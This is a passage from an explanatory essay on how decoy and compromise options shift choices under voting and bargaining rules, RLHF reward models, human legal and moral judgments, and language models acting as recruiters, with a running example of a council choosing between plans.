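D can at most tie. If (6,4) is added to P and Q, its smaller share is 4/5, the same as P's, so the rule returns both options. Nagahisa and Tanaka proved that no rule for finite menus can meet all five conditions that single out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and also exclude every dominated option. In practice, an arbiter can prevent such ties by deleting dominated options before applying the rule, which leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

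Nagahisa and Tanaka's independence condition covers more than dominated options. If an added option leaves every group's best result unchanged and the rule doesn't choose it, the choice stays the same. An unchosen option can therefore affect this rule's choice only by becoming some group's new favourite.

The council's plan A gives the families and the older residents (90,40), and plan B gives them (60,60). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides each group's result by the best result available to that group, then picks the plan whose smaller share is largest. A and B tie because each has a smaller share of two thirds. Adding plan D, at (80,30), changes neither group's best result, so the tie remains. Adding plan E, at (100,10), raises the families' best result to 100, which lowers B's smaller share to 0.60 and leaves A's at 0.67. A, now the middle plan, wins through a compromise effect that comes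 entirely from the division.

### How a worse option changes a Borda count

The Borda rule has the opposite weakness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

With only red and blue on the menu, blue wins by three points to two. With green added, red gets two points from each of the first two voters and one from each of the others, for a total of seven. Blue gets two points from each of its three supporters, for six, and green gets two. Red now wins, although all five voters prefer red to green and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

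This is an attraction effect. Red dominates green, but blue doesn't, because two voters prefer green to blue. In general, adding an option *z* changes *x*'s lead over *y* by the number of voters who prefer *x* to *z*, minus the number who prefer *y* to *z*. Here the change is five minus three, or two points, which turns red's one-point deficit into a one-point lead.

The example violates Nash's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives because the added option changes the menu. Arrow's version can be violated with green on the menu throughout. If the first two voters move green from second place to last, red still has 7 points, but blue now has 8 and wins. Again, no voter has changed how they rank red against blue.

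The Borda rule can't produce a compromise effect of the usual kind. Suppose some voters rank the options *x*, *y*, *z* and the rest rank them *z*, *y*, *x*. The voters who prefer *x* to *z* also prefer *y* to *z*, and the rest prefer *z* to both, so adding *z* raises the scores of *x* and *y* by the same amount. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model of one person choosing between products. Its additive rule, which credits a product for its rank on each attribute, reproduces the attraction effect but not the compromise effect.

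*Fallback bargaining*, a rule de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) studied in *Reason-based choice*, produces both by using the same rank points differently. It applies Least Misery to each group's Borda points. With only A and B on the council's menu, each plan gets no points from one group, so the rule returns both. Adding D gives A two points from the families and one from the older residents, while B still gets none from the families. Adding E to A and B instead gives A one point from each group, while B and E each get none from one group. In both cases the rule chooses A alone.

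De Clippel and Eliaz tried to explain shoppers' behaviour by modelling each shopper as two inner selves reaching a compromise. They point out that the same mathematics describes two people bargaining. They show that if the rule first deletes dominated options, the attraction effect disappears but the compromise effect remains.

| Rule, with two groups of equal weight | Can a dominated option shift the choice between A and B? | Can an unchosen extreme shift it? |
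|---|---|---|
| Additive, Nash product, Least Misery | No | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | Yes |
| Borda | Yes | No |
| Fallback bargaining | Yes | Yes |
| Fallback bargaining without dominated options | No | Yes |

An AI arbiter that moves towards the middle option after someone adds an extreme one may be measuring concessions against each group's best available result, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does. A tester can't conclude from this move that the arbiter has a psychological bias, because none of these rules involves one.

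A dominated decoy is a more telling test. If adding one changes the recommendation, the arbiter isn't following any of the four rules in the list that use ratings. It could still be counting ranks, as a Borda arbiter does. A tester can check by changing the ratings without changing the rankings, which would leave a Borda arbiter's answers the same.

### Arrow's theorem and comparable ratings

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that, like Borda's, work from rankings. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings and return a single complete and transitive social ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule satisfies all three of these conditions:

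- If everybody prefers *x* to *y*, the social ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- The social ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.

Borda fails the second condition. Ranking each pair by majority vote satisfies all three but may not give a transitive ranking, since majorities can prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

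An arbiter that receives only rankings must therefore give up one of the theorem's conditions, but the theorem doesn't show how often the problem will arise. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this by removing each candidate in turn and measuring how much the order of the remaining candidates changes. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the order, and 0 means that every removal reverses it completely. The colour example scores two thirds, because removing green reverses red and blue while the other two removals have no effect.

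Sana and colleagues applied the measure to 1,070 Scottish local elections. Borda did better than plurality voting, two forms of approval voting and the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses. This result is reassuring about ordinary candidates but less so about decoys, since someone who knows the rule can design an option to exploit it.

Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. Maskin's weaker condition also lets the social ranking of two options depend on how many others a voter places between them. Only the Borda rule satisfies this condition together with several other requirements. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result from a continuum of voters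 to a finite number.

On this view, the two voters who ranked green between red and blue have shown that they care more about the difference between the two than the three voters who ranked nothing between them. That may be a fair guess when the options arise independently, but it is a poor one when a supporter of red has added green so that it falls just below red.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it does not apply to an arbiter that uses comparable ratings, where a 7 from one group means as much as a 7 from the other. With such ratings, the additive rule respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and compares any two options using only the ratings of those two. If Q's ratings rose from (5,5) to (5,7), its total would be 12 to P's 11, and the additive rule would switch from P to Q even though neither group's ranking had changed.

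Scholars have long disagreed about whether ratings can be comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow held that comparing different people's utilities is meaningless, while Amartya Sen argued that a social planner may be justified in using such comparisons. The theorem shows that an arbiter can do little without such comparisons, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

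Rescaling ratings to make them comparable can also bring menu effects back. Suppose an arbiter stretches each group's ratings so that its worst option on the menu scores 0 and its best scores 1, and then adds them. Plans A and B tie at one point each. When D joins the menu, the older residents' lowest rating falls from 40 to 30, which raises their score for A from 0 to one third. A now wins by 1.33 to 1. Because the rescaling depends on the menu, a dominated option can change the result, which it can't do under the plain additive rule. An arbiter can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale before anyone draws up the menu.

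### Reward models that count like Borda

A language model may have absorbed a rule of this kind in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the response they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The standard method assumes that the probability of a person preferring response *y* to response *z* is 1/(1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))), where *r* is the score.

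When people disagree, one set of scores has to represent all of them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal case, with complete information about every pair of responses and a separate score for each response. The best-fitting scores then rank responses by their average win rate, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. This ranking is the Borda order. It arises because the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the score.

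In the colour example, red wins 40% of comparisons with blue and all comparisons with green, for an average of 70%. Blue wins 60% of comparisons with red and 60% with green, so it averages 60%. The reward model therefore scores red above blue, although a majority prefers blue to red. Without green in the data, it would score blue higher.

Practice differs from the ideal case. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems first replace the split votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, so blue would come first. Real reward models also can't give every response an independent score. A model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can score a response below one that everybody considers worse, which a Borda count would never do.

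The responses in the training data, including any decoys, can affect the scores a reward model learns. After training, a model that scores each response separately gives it the same score whatever else is available, so picking the highest score from any list satisfies alpha. But if the prompt itself lists the council's plans, adding a plan changes the prompt, which may change the scores.

### Near-duplicates and the proposed repairs

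Training data for language models contain many near-copies, because a model asked the same question many times tends to paraphrase a few basic answers. Under the Borda formula, each extra copy of an answer gives the biggest boost to the rival that beats that answer most often. The number of paraphrases can therefore affect which answer gets the highest reward.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method is not robust to such copies. They call a method robust if adding a sufficiently close copy of a response barely changes the existing scores and the copy gets nearly the same score as the original. They also tested the standard method on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance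 got the highest average reward with the original data, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Procaccia and colleagues' repair gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. It treats responses as points in a space and weights each by the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response. In their example, three responses sit at corners of a square, and the one at (1,1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy at (0.9,1) cuts that weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two corners lose little weight. They proved that this version is robust to near-copies, and in the Paris experiment its average rewards hardly changed.

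Someone still has to choose the space and the measure of distance. Halpern and colleagues say that the repair replaces the task of detecting duplicates with that of specifying when responses count as close. The proof also assumes that people's preferences change gradually as responses change, so that people are about equally likely to choose either of two near-copies.

The repair therefore doesn't protect against every decoy. Suppose green is a clumsy paraphrase of red, and the method gives blue half the total weight and red and green a quarter each. If people were indifferent between red and its paraphrase, blue would have a weighted win rate of 0.55 and red 0.45 (counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win). But if everyone consistently prefers red to the paraphrase, as in the original example, red's rate rises to 0.575 and red beats blue despite the repair.

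Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda-like step with *maximal lotteries*. A lottery assigns a probability to each option. It is maximal if no other lottery has a positive expected vote margin against it when one option is drawn from each. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability, so blue wins the colour example with or without green. If red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, all by two votes to one, each colour gets a probability of one third.

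Removing an option that a maximal lottery gives zero probability leaves that lottery maximal, and dominated options always get zero probability. Adding or removing an option with positive probability can change the probabilities of the others. In the three-colour cycle, blue loses to red when they are the only options, but adding green raises blue's probability from zero to one third, which violates regularity.

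Developers can train a language model in this way using Nash learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for producing responses that people prefer to those of its strongest rival. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this method approximates a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues add that, under the standard model of noisy comparisons, no rule using the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee a substantially smaller worst-case loss of total welfare. They also note that near-copies of an option can affect a maximal lottery, however close they are, although exact copies don't.

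Maximal lotteries give little guidance when two groups have equal weight. Plans A and B each have one group's support, so every lottery between them is maximal, and adding plan D doesn't change that. The council would still need another rule to choose between A and B.

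## Human verdicts and moral trade-offs when an option is added

An AI arbiter that switches to plan A because plan D is on the list may do no worse than the people who would otherwise decide. Most experiments on menu effects in people have used products or gambles. Fewer have used legal disputes and moral trade-offs, which are closer to the council's problem because one side gains at another's expense.

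### Beers, cars and batteries

Huber, Payne and Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982, and Simonson repeated the test with 372 marketing students, giving different students different menus. These are the percentages who chose each beer and car.

| Option | Only these two on the menu | Decoy beside the first | Decoy beside the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer at $1.90, quality 65 | 31 | 43 | 19 |
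| Beer at $2.80, quality 75 | 69 | 55 | 77 |
| Car with ride quality 83, 24 miles per gallon | 39 | 62 | 23 |
| Car with ride quality 73, 33 miles per gallon | 61 | 33 | 76 |

Between 1% and 5% of the students chose the decoys. Each of the four products gained share when it was the target, so the result doesn't depend on students liking cheap beer or smooth cars.

Simonson also tested the compromise effect, in five other product categories. On average, a product's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option than when it wasn't. The effect appeared even when the extreme option was unavailable. Students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the list also described an out-of-stock battery with a 10-hour life and no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When the out-of-stock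 battery lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, only 40% did. A council that leaves a rejected plan in its briefing papers could influence readers in the same way.

### Settlements, damages and verdicts

Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, reported five experiments on legal choices. They found both the compromise effect and the attraction effect, which they call *contrast*.

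One of the experiments concerned a university teacher who believed that her employer had denied her tenure because she was a woman. Guthrie (2003), in *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, describes it in detail. Students on a course about the psychology of gender imagined that they were representing her. She wanted money, a public admission of liability and a commitment to affirmative action in her department, and she didn't know how to weigh these aims. The university made two offers:

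- It would pay her $45,000 and admit liability.
- It would adopt an affirmative action plan, without paying damages or admitting liability.

The students split evenly between the two. Another group also saw a third offer, in which the university would admit liability and pay $35,000 to the teacher's favourite charity. This is worse than the first offer, because she could take the $45,000, give $35,000 of it to the charity and keep the rest. In this group, 74% recommended the first offer. This violates regularity, because the first offer's share rose by 24 points when an option was added.

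Guthrie found a larger shift in a dispute between two law partners who were splitting up and both wanted the same painting. First-year law students played one of the partners. They could let the other partner keep the painting for an immediate $20,000, or sell it back to the artist and split the $40,000 proceeds. Only 35% let the partner keep it. When students were given a third option, letting the partner pay the $20,000 in four yearly instalments, 70% let the partner keep it.

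The students in the first experiment advised one side and those in the second acted as one, so none of them were arbiters. Their choices show how a decoy can affect what a party will accept, which matters to a mediator who drafts proposals. Negotiation manuals tell the parties to propose as many options as possible, but Guthrie objects that every extra option can distort the choice among the others. Guthrie thinks lawyers resist this better than their clients do, and that a shrewd lawyer could use it against the other side.

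An experiment with American federal magistrate judges comes closer to arbitration. *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) discusses it as an example of how irrelevant information affects judgments. The judges had to set compensation for a man who lost the use of his legs when a delivery company's badly maintained truck hit him. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Only two judges granted the request. Those who went on to set damages awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who had not seen the request awarded an average of $1.25 million.

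The judges were weighing one party's loss against another's cost, and the award was 29% lower when they had an added option that almost all of them rejected. But the request also included a low figure. People's estimates often move towards a number they have just seen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the option from that of the number.

Adding a verdict can also change the outcome of a trial even when jurors' preferences are consistent. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* describes an experiment by Vidmar in which 54% of mock jurors in a murder case acquitted when first-degree murder was the only guilty verdict available, compared with 8% when they could also convict on lesser charges. A juror who prefers manslaughter to acquittal, and acquittal to murder, would change verdicts in this way without changing that ranking. Adding lesser verdicts reduced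 both acquittals and convictions for first-degree murder. Kelman and colleagues' results are harder to explain with a single ranking, because adding an option made an existing one more attractive.

### Why some experiments always show three options

Comparing a two-plan menu with a three-plan menu does not separate the effect of plan D's position relative to A and B from the effect of having more plans to consider. Somebody who can weigh two plans carefully might use a cruder method with three, such as looking only at the families' scores. A would then gain because the menu is longer, and an added plan close to B might have helped A just as much.

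Showing three options every time and changing only the decoy keeps the menu length constant. One menu has A, B and a decoy that A dominates, while the other has A, B and a decoy that B dominates. Any systematic difference in choices between the menus must therefore come from the decoy.

Neither menu contains the other, so property alpha doesn't apply to them directly. But a person who picks A from the first menu and B from the second has still violated it, provided they have a strict preference on each menu. If A and B were the only options, they would have to choose one of them. If they would choose A, picking B from the second menu violates alpha, and if they would choose B, picking A from the first does.

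Under regularity, neither A nor B can have a larger share beside its own decoy than when only A and B are available. The shares in the two-option menu add up to 100%, so the two shares beside decoys can't add up to more than that. In Simonson's experiment, they add up to 120% for the beers and 138% for the cars.

An experimenter who shows the same person both menus also has to allow for random inconsistency. Someone who tossed a coin each time would pick the target from both menus in a quarter of cases, which looks like an attraction effect, and the competitor from both menus in another quarter. Since random choice produces both patterns equally often, only a difference between their frequencies is evidence that the decoy matters.

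### Rescue plans and other conflicts

In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) used this design for moral choices. In the first experiment, 51 students chose between emergency plans for a town hit by a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33, so the expected numbers saved were almost identical, at 10 and 9.9. The decoy for A had a 40% chance of saving 22 people, and the decoy for B had a 25% chance of saving 33. Each student answered ten such pairs of questions in random order.

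Most students chose the same plan whichever decoy they saw. Students switched to the decoy's target in between 10% and 20% of pairs, depending on how Hao and Lewis counted. When the decoy was worse than its target in only one respect, as in this example, students chose the target both times in 84% of their switches between A and B. That share was 76% when the decoy was worse in both respects, and 33% with a control decoy that was worse than both A and B.

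A separate group of 150 students faced the same numbers as gambles for money, and 66% of their switches favoured the target when the decoy was worse in one respect. So there is no sign that people become more consistent when lives are at stake. But Hao and Lewis ran the two experiments at different times and didn't assign students to them at random.

The second and third experiments were larger online studies with a wider range of conflicts, and many of the options had no numbers attached. In the second, 475 participants saw the two versions of each question on different days. In the third, 456 participants saw both versions in one session, mixed with unrelated questions. The table gives the percentage of switches that favoured the target when the decoy was worse in one respect. A figure of 50 means the decoy had no effect.

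| Conflict | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery of an emergency drug or less pollution | 68 | 89 |
| Number of people to rescue or chance of success | 59 | 70 |
| Severity of an unavoidable injury or its probability | 79 | 62 |
| Prisoner's motive or risk of reoffending | 63 | 54 |
| Prisoner's motive or age of the victim | 54 | 61 |
| Cheap laptop or fair treatment of workers | 43 | 93 |
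| Cheap boots or fair treatment of workers | 24 | 82 |

The drug delivery case is the closest of these to the council's problem, because speed helps the patients while the pollution harms other people. It produced one of the clearer effects in both experiments. But the participants judged speed and pollution levels, not scores that patients and neighbours supplied, so this is evidence about moral choice and only indirectly about arbitration.

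In the laptop and boots questions, the decoy's effect depended heavily on the balance between the options. The prices in the second experiment were close together, and most people chose the company that treated its workers better, so a decoy had little chance of changing their minds. Hao and Lewis widened the price differences for the third experiment, and most of the switches then went in the direction the decoy favored.

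The overall effect was modest. In the second experiment, participants followed the decoy in 22% of pairs and went against it in 15%, a difference of seven points. Decoys that were worse in both respects had no overall effect, as participants followed them in 23% of pairs and went against them in 23%. In the third experiment, about 80% of answers were consistent, and the differences were about five points. Participants saw both versions in the same session, so they may have remembered their earlier answers.

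Hao and Lewis also told some participants in the third experiment that one option might dominate another, and explained what that meant. This did not change the strength of the effect. Training in ethics does not seem to prevent reversals either. Horvath and Wiegmann, whose 2022 work Hao and Lewis cite, found them both in people with expertise in ethics and philosophy and in people without it. Their study used dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to let a runaway trolley kill several people or divert it so that it kills one. Herne had already found reversals in hypothetical policy choices in 1997.

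### When people disagree about which option is worse

An experimenter can easily show that saving 22 people is worse than saving 25 with the same probability. It is harder to find a clearly worse reason for committing a robbery. In one of Hao and Lewis's questions, the participant had to release one of three prisoners from an overcrowded jail:

- The first robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet.
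- The second robbed a child to help his own sick child.
- The third robbed a child to help a sick parent.

Hao and Lewis intended the third prisoner as a decoy for the second, because more than half of the 57 students in a preliminary study thought that helping a sick child was a better excuse than helping a parent. For someone who feels more strongly about helping a parent, the third prisoner dominates the second. That person would choose the intended decoy, and their choice would look like an error.

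Hao and Lewis tested whether such differences in ranking could explain why some questions produced larger effects than others. They simulated 500 participants, giving each the rankings of a real student from the preliminary study. The simulation reproduced much of the variation between questions, both in how often people switched and in how often they chose the decoy. But it predicted more switches against the decoy than people made. The main results also didn't change when Hao and Lewis left out the answers of people whose choices contradicted the assumed rankings, so differences in ranking are probably only part of the explanation.

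Anyone who wants to remove decoys from an arbiter's menu faces the same difficulty. An official who had guessed the residents' scores for plan D from the cost of the playground equipment might have been wrong about what the families wanted.

### Flights, drinks and pictures

Some researchers doubt that the attraction effect matters much outside experiments like these. Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported in 2014 that it often disappears when people see pictures or taste drinks instead of reading numbers. Hao and Lewis found it with several options that they described in words, such as a robber's motive, so the effect doesn't require numbers. But their descriptions were still short and easy to compare.

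The largest test in a real market, reported in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2021), found no evidence of an attraction effect. The experiment covered 146,851 searches on a flight-booking website in 2019. The website normally recommended the cheapest and the fastest flights above its list of results. For some users, it also recommended a third flight that was worse than one of these two in price, duration or both, but not worse than the other.

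The third recommendation didn't make users more likely to select a flight or change which flight they selected. About 17% of users selected a flight at least once, with or without it. In searches where the website could have chosen a decoy for either recommended flight, users selected the target and the competitor about 2% of the time each. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the target's true share of these selections was at most about 55%. In Simonson's experiment, the corresponding shares were 62% for the beers and 71% for the cars, so an effect of that size would have been visible.

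Rafai and colleagues then divided the searches into twelve subgroups, for example by list length, price and device. One subgroup, people searching more than four weeks before departure, showed a small attraction effect (2.26% against 1.72%). With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance, and people searching closer to departure tended slightly the other way.

Unlike plan D, which was added to the council's menu, the decoy flight in this experiment was already in the full list, which had an average of nearly 40 flights. The website only made it more prominent. Users could also care about the airline or the departure time, in which case the decoy wasn't really worse for them, and they could leave without booking. Doyle and colleagues had earlier found the effect among real customers in a grocery store, partly by putting damaged cans of baked beans on the shelf. A shopper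 choosing among three kinds of beans can see at once that one is a bad buy.

An arbiter's menu may resemble either case. The council's two or three plans, with a score for each group, are much like a laboratory menu, while two hundred written proposals are more like the flight website.

### Why an unwanted option might matter

Simonson's explanation is that people look for reasons they can defend. Someone who can't decide whether price or quality matters more can at least point out that the target is better than the decoy, which is true whatever anyone's tastes are. If this is right, the effect should grow when people expect to justify themselves. Simonson told half the students that the class would evaluate their choices and promised the others confidentiality. Among those expecting an evaluation, a brand's share was on average 41 points higher when it was the target than when its rival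 was, compared with 24 points among the others.

The compromise effect hardly changed, although a smaller pilot study had found that it also grew. An arbiter who must give reasons to both sides therefore has more cause to worry about a decoy like plan D than about an extreme option like plan E. Asking for a written justification as a safeguard might make the problem worse.

A second explanation is that the decoy widens the range of values, as plan D did for the older residents' scores. In the rescue example, the decoy beside A widens the range in survivors from eight to 11. If this explanation is right, any option with few enough survivors should help A, even if B also dominates that option. The control decoys in Hao and Lewis's experiments widened the range this way but didn't help the target. Rafai and colleagues also cite work in which widening the range further didn't reliably strengthen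 the effect.

Bordalo and colleagues offer a related account, in which people pay most attention to whatever stands out from the average. In their example, a buyer chooses between a French wine that they value at $30 and that sells for $20, and an Australian wine that they value at $20 and that sells for $10. The French wine is 33% above the average price but only 20% above the average quality. Its price stands out more than its quality, so the buyer chooses the Australian wine. Then the shop adds a $30 wine of the same quality as the French one. The average price rises to $20, the same as the French wine's price, so the French wine's quality now stands out and the buyer switches to it.

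On this account, an option only has to come to mind to have an effect, which fits Simonson's result with out-of-stock batteries. Bordalo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the magistrate judges. Almost any realistic award looks large next to $75,000, so the cost to the company stands out more than the victim's injuries.

A fourth possibility is that people give more weight to an option's disadvantages than to its advantages. Suppose an arbiter compares each plan with every other plan on the menu, counts losses double and averages the results. Plans that give two groups (70,30) and (50,50) tie at −20, because each is 20 points better for one group and 20 points worse for the other. If somebody adds (30,70), the (50,50) plan still averages −20, since it differs from the new plan by 20 points each way. The (70,30) plan differs from the new one by 40 points each way, so its average drops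 to −30 and (50,50) wins. The same calculation favours a plan that dominates another, since it has only advantages in that comparison.

If people weigh disadvantages in this way, the parties' own ratings may also depend on the menu. Guthrie describes an experiment by Brenner, Rottenstreich and Sood in which people who considered each trip alone would pay an average of $131 for a return flight to Los Angeles and $206 for one to Seattle. People who first ranked four trips would pay only $93 and $131. The two valuations fell by different proportions, and the gap between them shrank by about half. So an arbiter that collects ratings after the residents have seen the whole list could change its recommendation when a plan is added, even if it uses the additive rule.

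The last explanation treats the effect as a result of sensible reasoning rather than a mistake. Hao and Lewis favour a model by Howes and colleagues in which people estimate each option's value imprecisely and also compare options one attribute at a time. Both kinds of information are unreliable, so it makes sense to combine them. Seeing that A beats D is some evidence that A is good, while B's mixed comparison with D is weaker evidence about B. A person who uses this evidence will sometimes switch choices when the decoy moves, but may still choose better on average than someone who ignores it.

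Hao and Lewis found some support for this among the students who chose gambles. Those who followed the decoy more often also chose gambles with a higher expected payoff. They found no such relationship for the rescue plans, perhaps because nearly everyone already chose plans with close to the highest expected number of survivors.

The explanations also differ on how time pressure should change the effect. Hurrying should weaken it if it comes from searching for reasons or making many comparisons, and Hao and Lewis cite a study by Pettibone in which it did. If the effect instead comes from a quick impression, hurrying should strengthen it, and Rafai and colleagues cite work by Gaudeul and Crosetto that suggests it does. Rafai and colleagues also cite findings that the effect is stronger in younger people and in those who trust their intuitions more.

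The model of noisy comparisons predicts that the decoy, D, is useful only to a chooser who is unsure how good A and B are. In the council's case, an arbiter that had every group's exact scores and a settled way of combining them would learn nothing about A or B by comparing them with D.

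## Language models choosing between job candidates and other two-attribute options

A language model that reads plans' exact scores from a list may still have no settled way to weigh one score against another. Experiments since 2023 show that adding an inferior third option can then change its choice. These experiments closely follow the marketing studies. Their options are job candidates, products or investments with two attributes, and none involves groups in a dispute.

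### Hiring a nurse

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and choose one candidate for a job. Each job required two qualifications, and the researchers told the models both were equally important. Some menus contained only a target and a competitor, while others also included a decoy.

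| Candidate | Jobs needing two kinds of experience | Jobs needing a degree and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years and 6 years | PhD and 3 years |
| Competitor | 6 years and 3 years | Bachelor's and 6 years |
| Decoy | 2 years and 5 years | Master's and 2 years |

The decoy is worse than the target on both attributes but better than the competitor on one. The jobs in the first column were nurse, welder, house cleaner and software developer, and those in the second were mechanical engineer and social psychologist. Because language models often choose options in a particular position on a list, Valkanova and Yordanov presented the candidates in all six possible orders and averaged the results. They read GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly from the model and collected 100 answers from GPT-4 for each order.

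Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs, and GPT-4 more likely to choose it for every job except mechanical engineer. These increases violate regularity. The average shift was larger in GPT-4. With the nurse candidates listed in one order, GPT-4 almost never chose the target from two candidates but almost always chose it once the decoy was added. However, the decoy was listed first in that order, where the competitor had been, so the order may explain part of the increase.

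Valkanova and Yordanov also tested a third candidate with every combination of qualifications. This candidate helped the target if only the target dominated it, helped the competitor if only the competitor dominated it, and made little difference if it was worse than both, so a longer list can't explain the overall effect. The mechanical engineer was an exception only because of the first decoy's qualifications. When the decoy had the same degree as the target, GPT-4 chose the target significantly more often.

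Some of the third candidates were better than the target but had no work permit, so the recruiter couldn't hire them. Including them sometimes raised the target's chances of being chosen too, though less consistently. For the council, the equivalent would be a better version of plan A that the council can't afford.

GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker ones. Adding a third candidate with one year of the first kind of experience and eight years of the second made the target the most balanced of the three, and the models chose it more often.

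A model could produce the attraction result without any human-like quirk, by counting pairwise wins on each qualification. Adding the decoy would then move it from a tie to favouring the target, just as adding plan D to the menu makes a Borda count favour plan A.

An employer who considers both qualifications equally important also loses nothing from the shift, because (3,6) and (6,3) are equally good, but the competitor loses a job. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the shift by sending a second, weaker CV under another name, and that an outdated CV left in the files could have the same effect by accident.

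### Same-gender decoys and a warning that failed

In a further test, Valkanova and Yordanov gave the candidates a gender by writing "his" or "her" instead of "their". The decoy's gender has no bearing on whether the target or the competitor is better qualified. But with GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target significantly more when the two had the same gender. Male targets gained from almost any decoy, while male decoys lowered a female target's chances in two of the six jobs. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average, although the decoy's gender seemed to matter for half of the jobs.

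Valkanova and Yordanov think a decoy works best when it is easy to compare with the target, even in irrelevant ways. If so, a version of plan D that copied plan A's headings and wording could help A more than a version with the same scores but a different format.

They also tried to remove the bias with a long warning in the prompt. It explained the attraction effect, described a biased choice between three interpreters, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any that another candidate dominates. The warning did not significantly change either model's average bias. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, and slightly increased it for other jobs. Four descriptions of the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

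This is weaker evidence against warnings than it looks, because six jobs are too few to detect a modest improvement. The prompt also required a single-letter answer, so the models couldn't write out the pairwise comparisons that the warning recommended. A model that reasons before answering might make better use of the advice, although an explanation of dominance didn't help the people in Hao and Lewis's experiment.

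Another kind of prompt asks the model to reconsider after it has answered. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that asking models this question led them to produce counter-evidence and alternative approaches, and that it helped with several biases, including discriminatory ones. It is uncertain whether the question would weaken a decoy's effect, because a model that has chosen A can defend its choice by correctly pointing out that A beats the decoy, D.

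Deleting dominated options before the model sees the list would remove plan D without relying on the model to follow advice, but it would not remove plan E.

### Shoppers, investors and digital twins

The recruiter experiment was the first to look for the attraction effect in hiring decisions by language models, but Itzhak and colleagues had already tested models on products in *Instructed to Bias* (2023). Their decoys differed from the target, the product the decoy was meant to help, by 25% or 50% in price, by 10 to 20 points in quality, or in both. When the target was the more expensive product, the change in its share ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 24, depending on the model.

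Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, also found effects in both directions when they tested several GPT models. They report attraction, compromise and similarity effects, along with *repulsion*, in which an inferior option makes the better option beside it less likely to be chosen. The models' suggestions and lists of pros and cons, which are closer to an arbiter's usual output than a single-letter answer is, also changed with the menu. Asking for an explained recommendation may therefore not remove the problem.

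A decoy can also have no effect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied *digital twins*, which are language models that imitate particular people using those people's answers to over 500 questions. In one of its 19 studies, 501 people and their twins chose a printer, a television and a phone plan by price and quality. One of the three menus had two options, another added a decoy, and the third added an extreme option.

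The decoy made people choose the target more often but had no significant effect on their twins' choices. The extreme option had no significant effect on people's choices, but it made the twins choose the intended middle option *less* often. Peng and colleagues wrote new product descriptions for the study, so the twins couldn't have learned the expected answers from published experiments.

These results do not clearly show that the twins choose consistently. The twins chose the target far more often than the people did, which left little room for a decoy to increase its share. Adding an extreme option can also take choices from the middle option even as the middle option gains relative to its other rival. Finally, the twins had to predict what somebody else would buy rather than decide which option was best.

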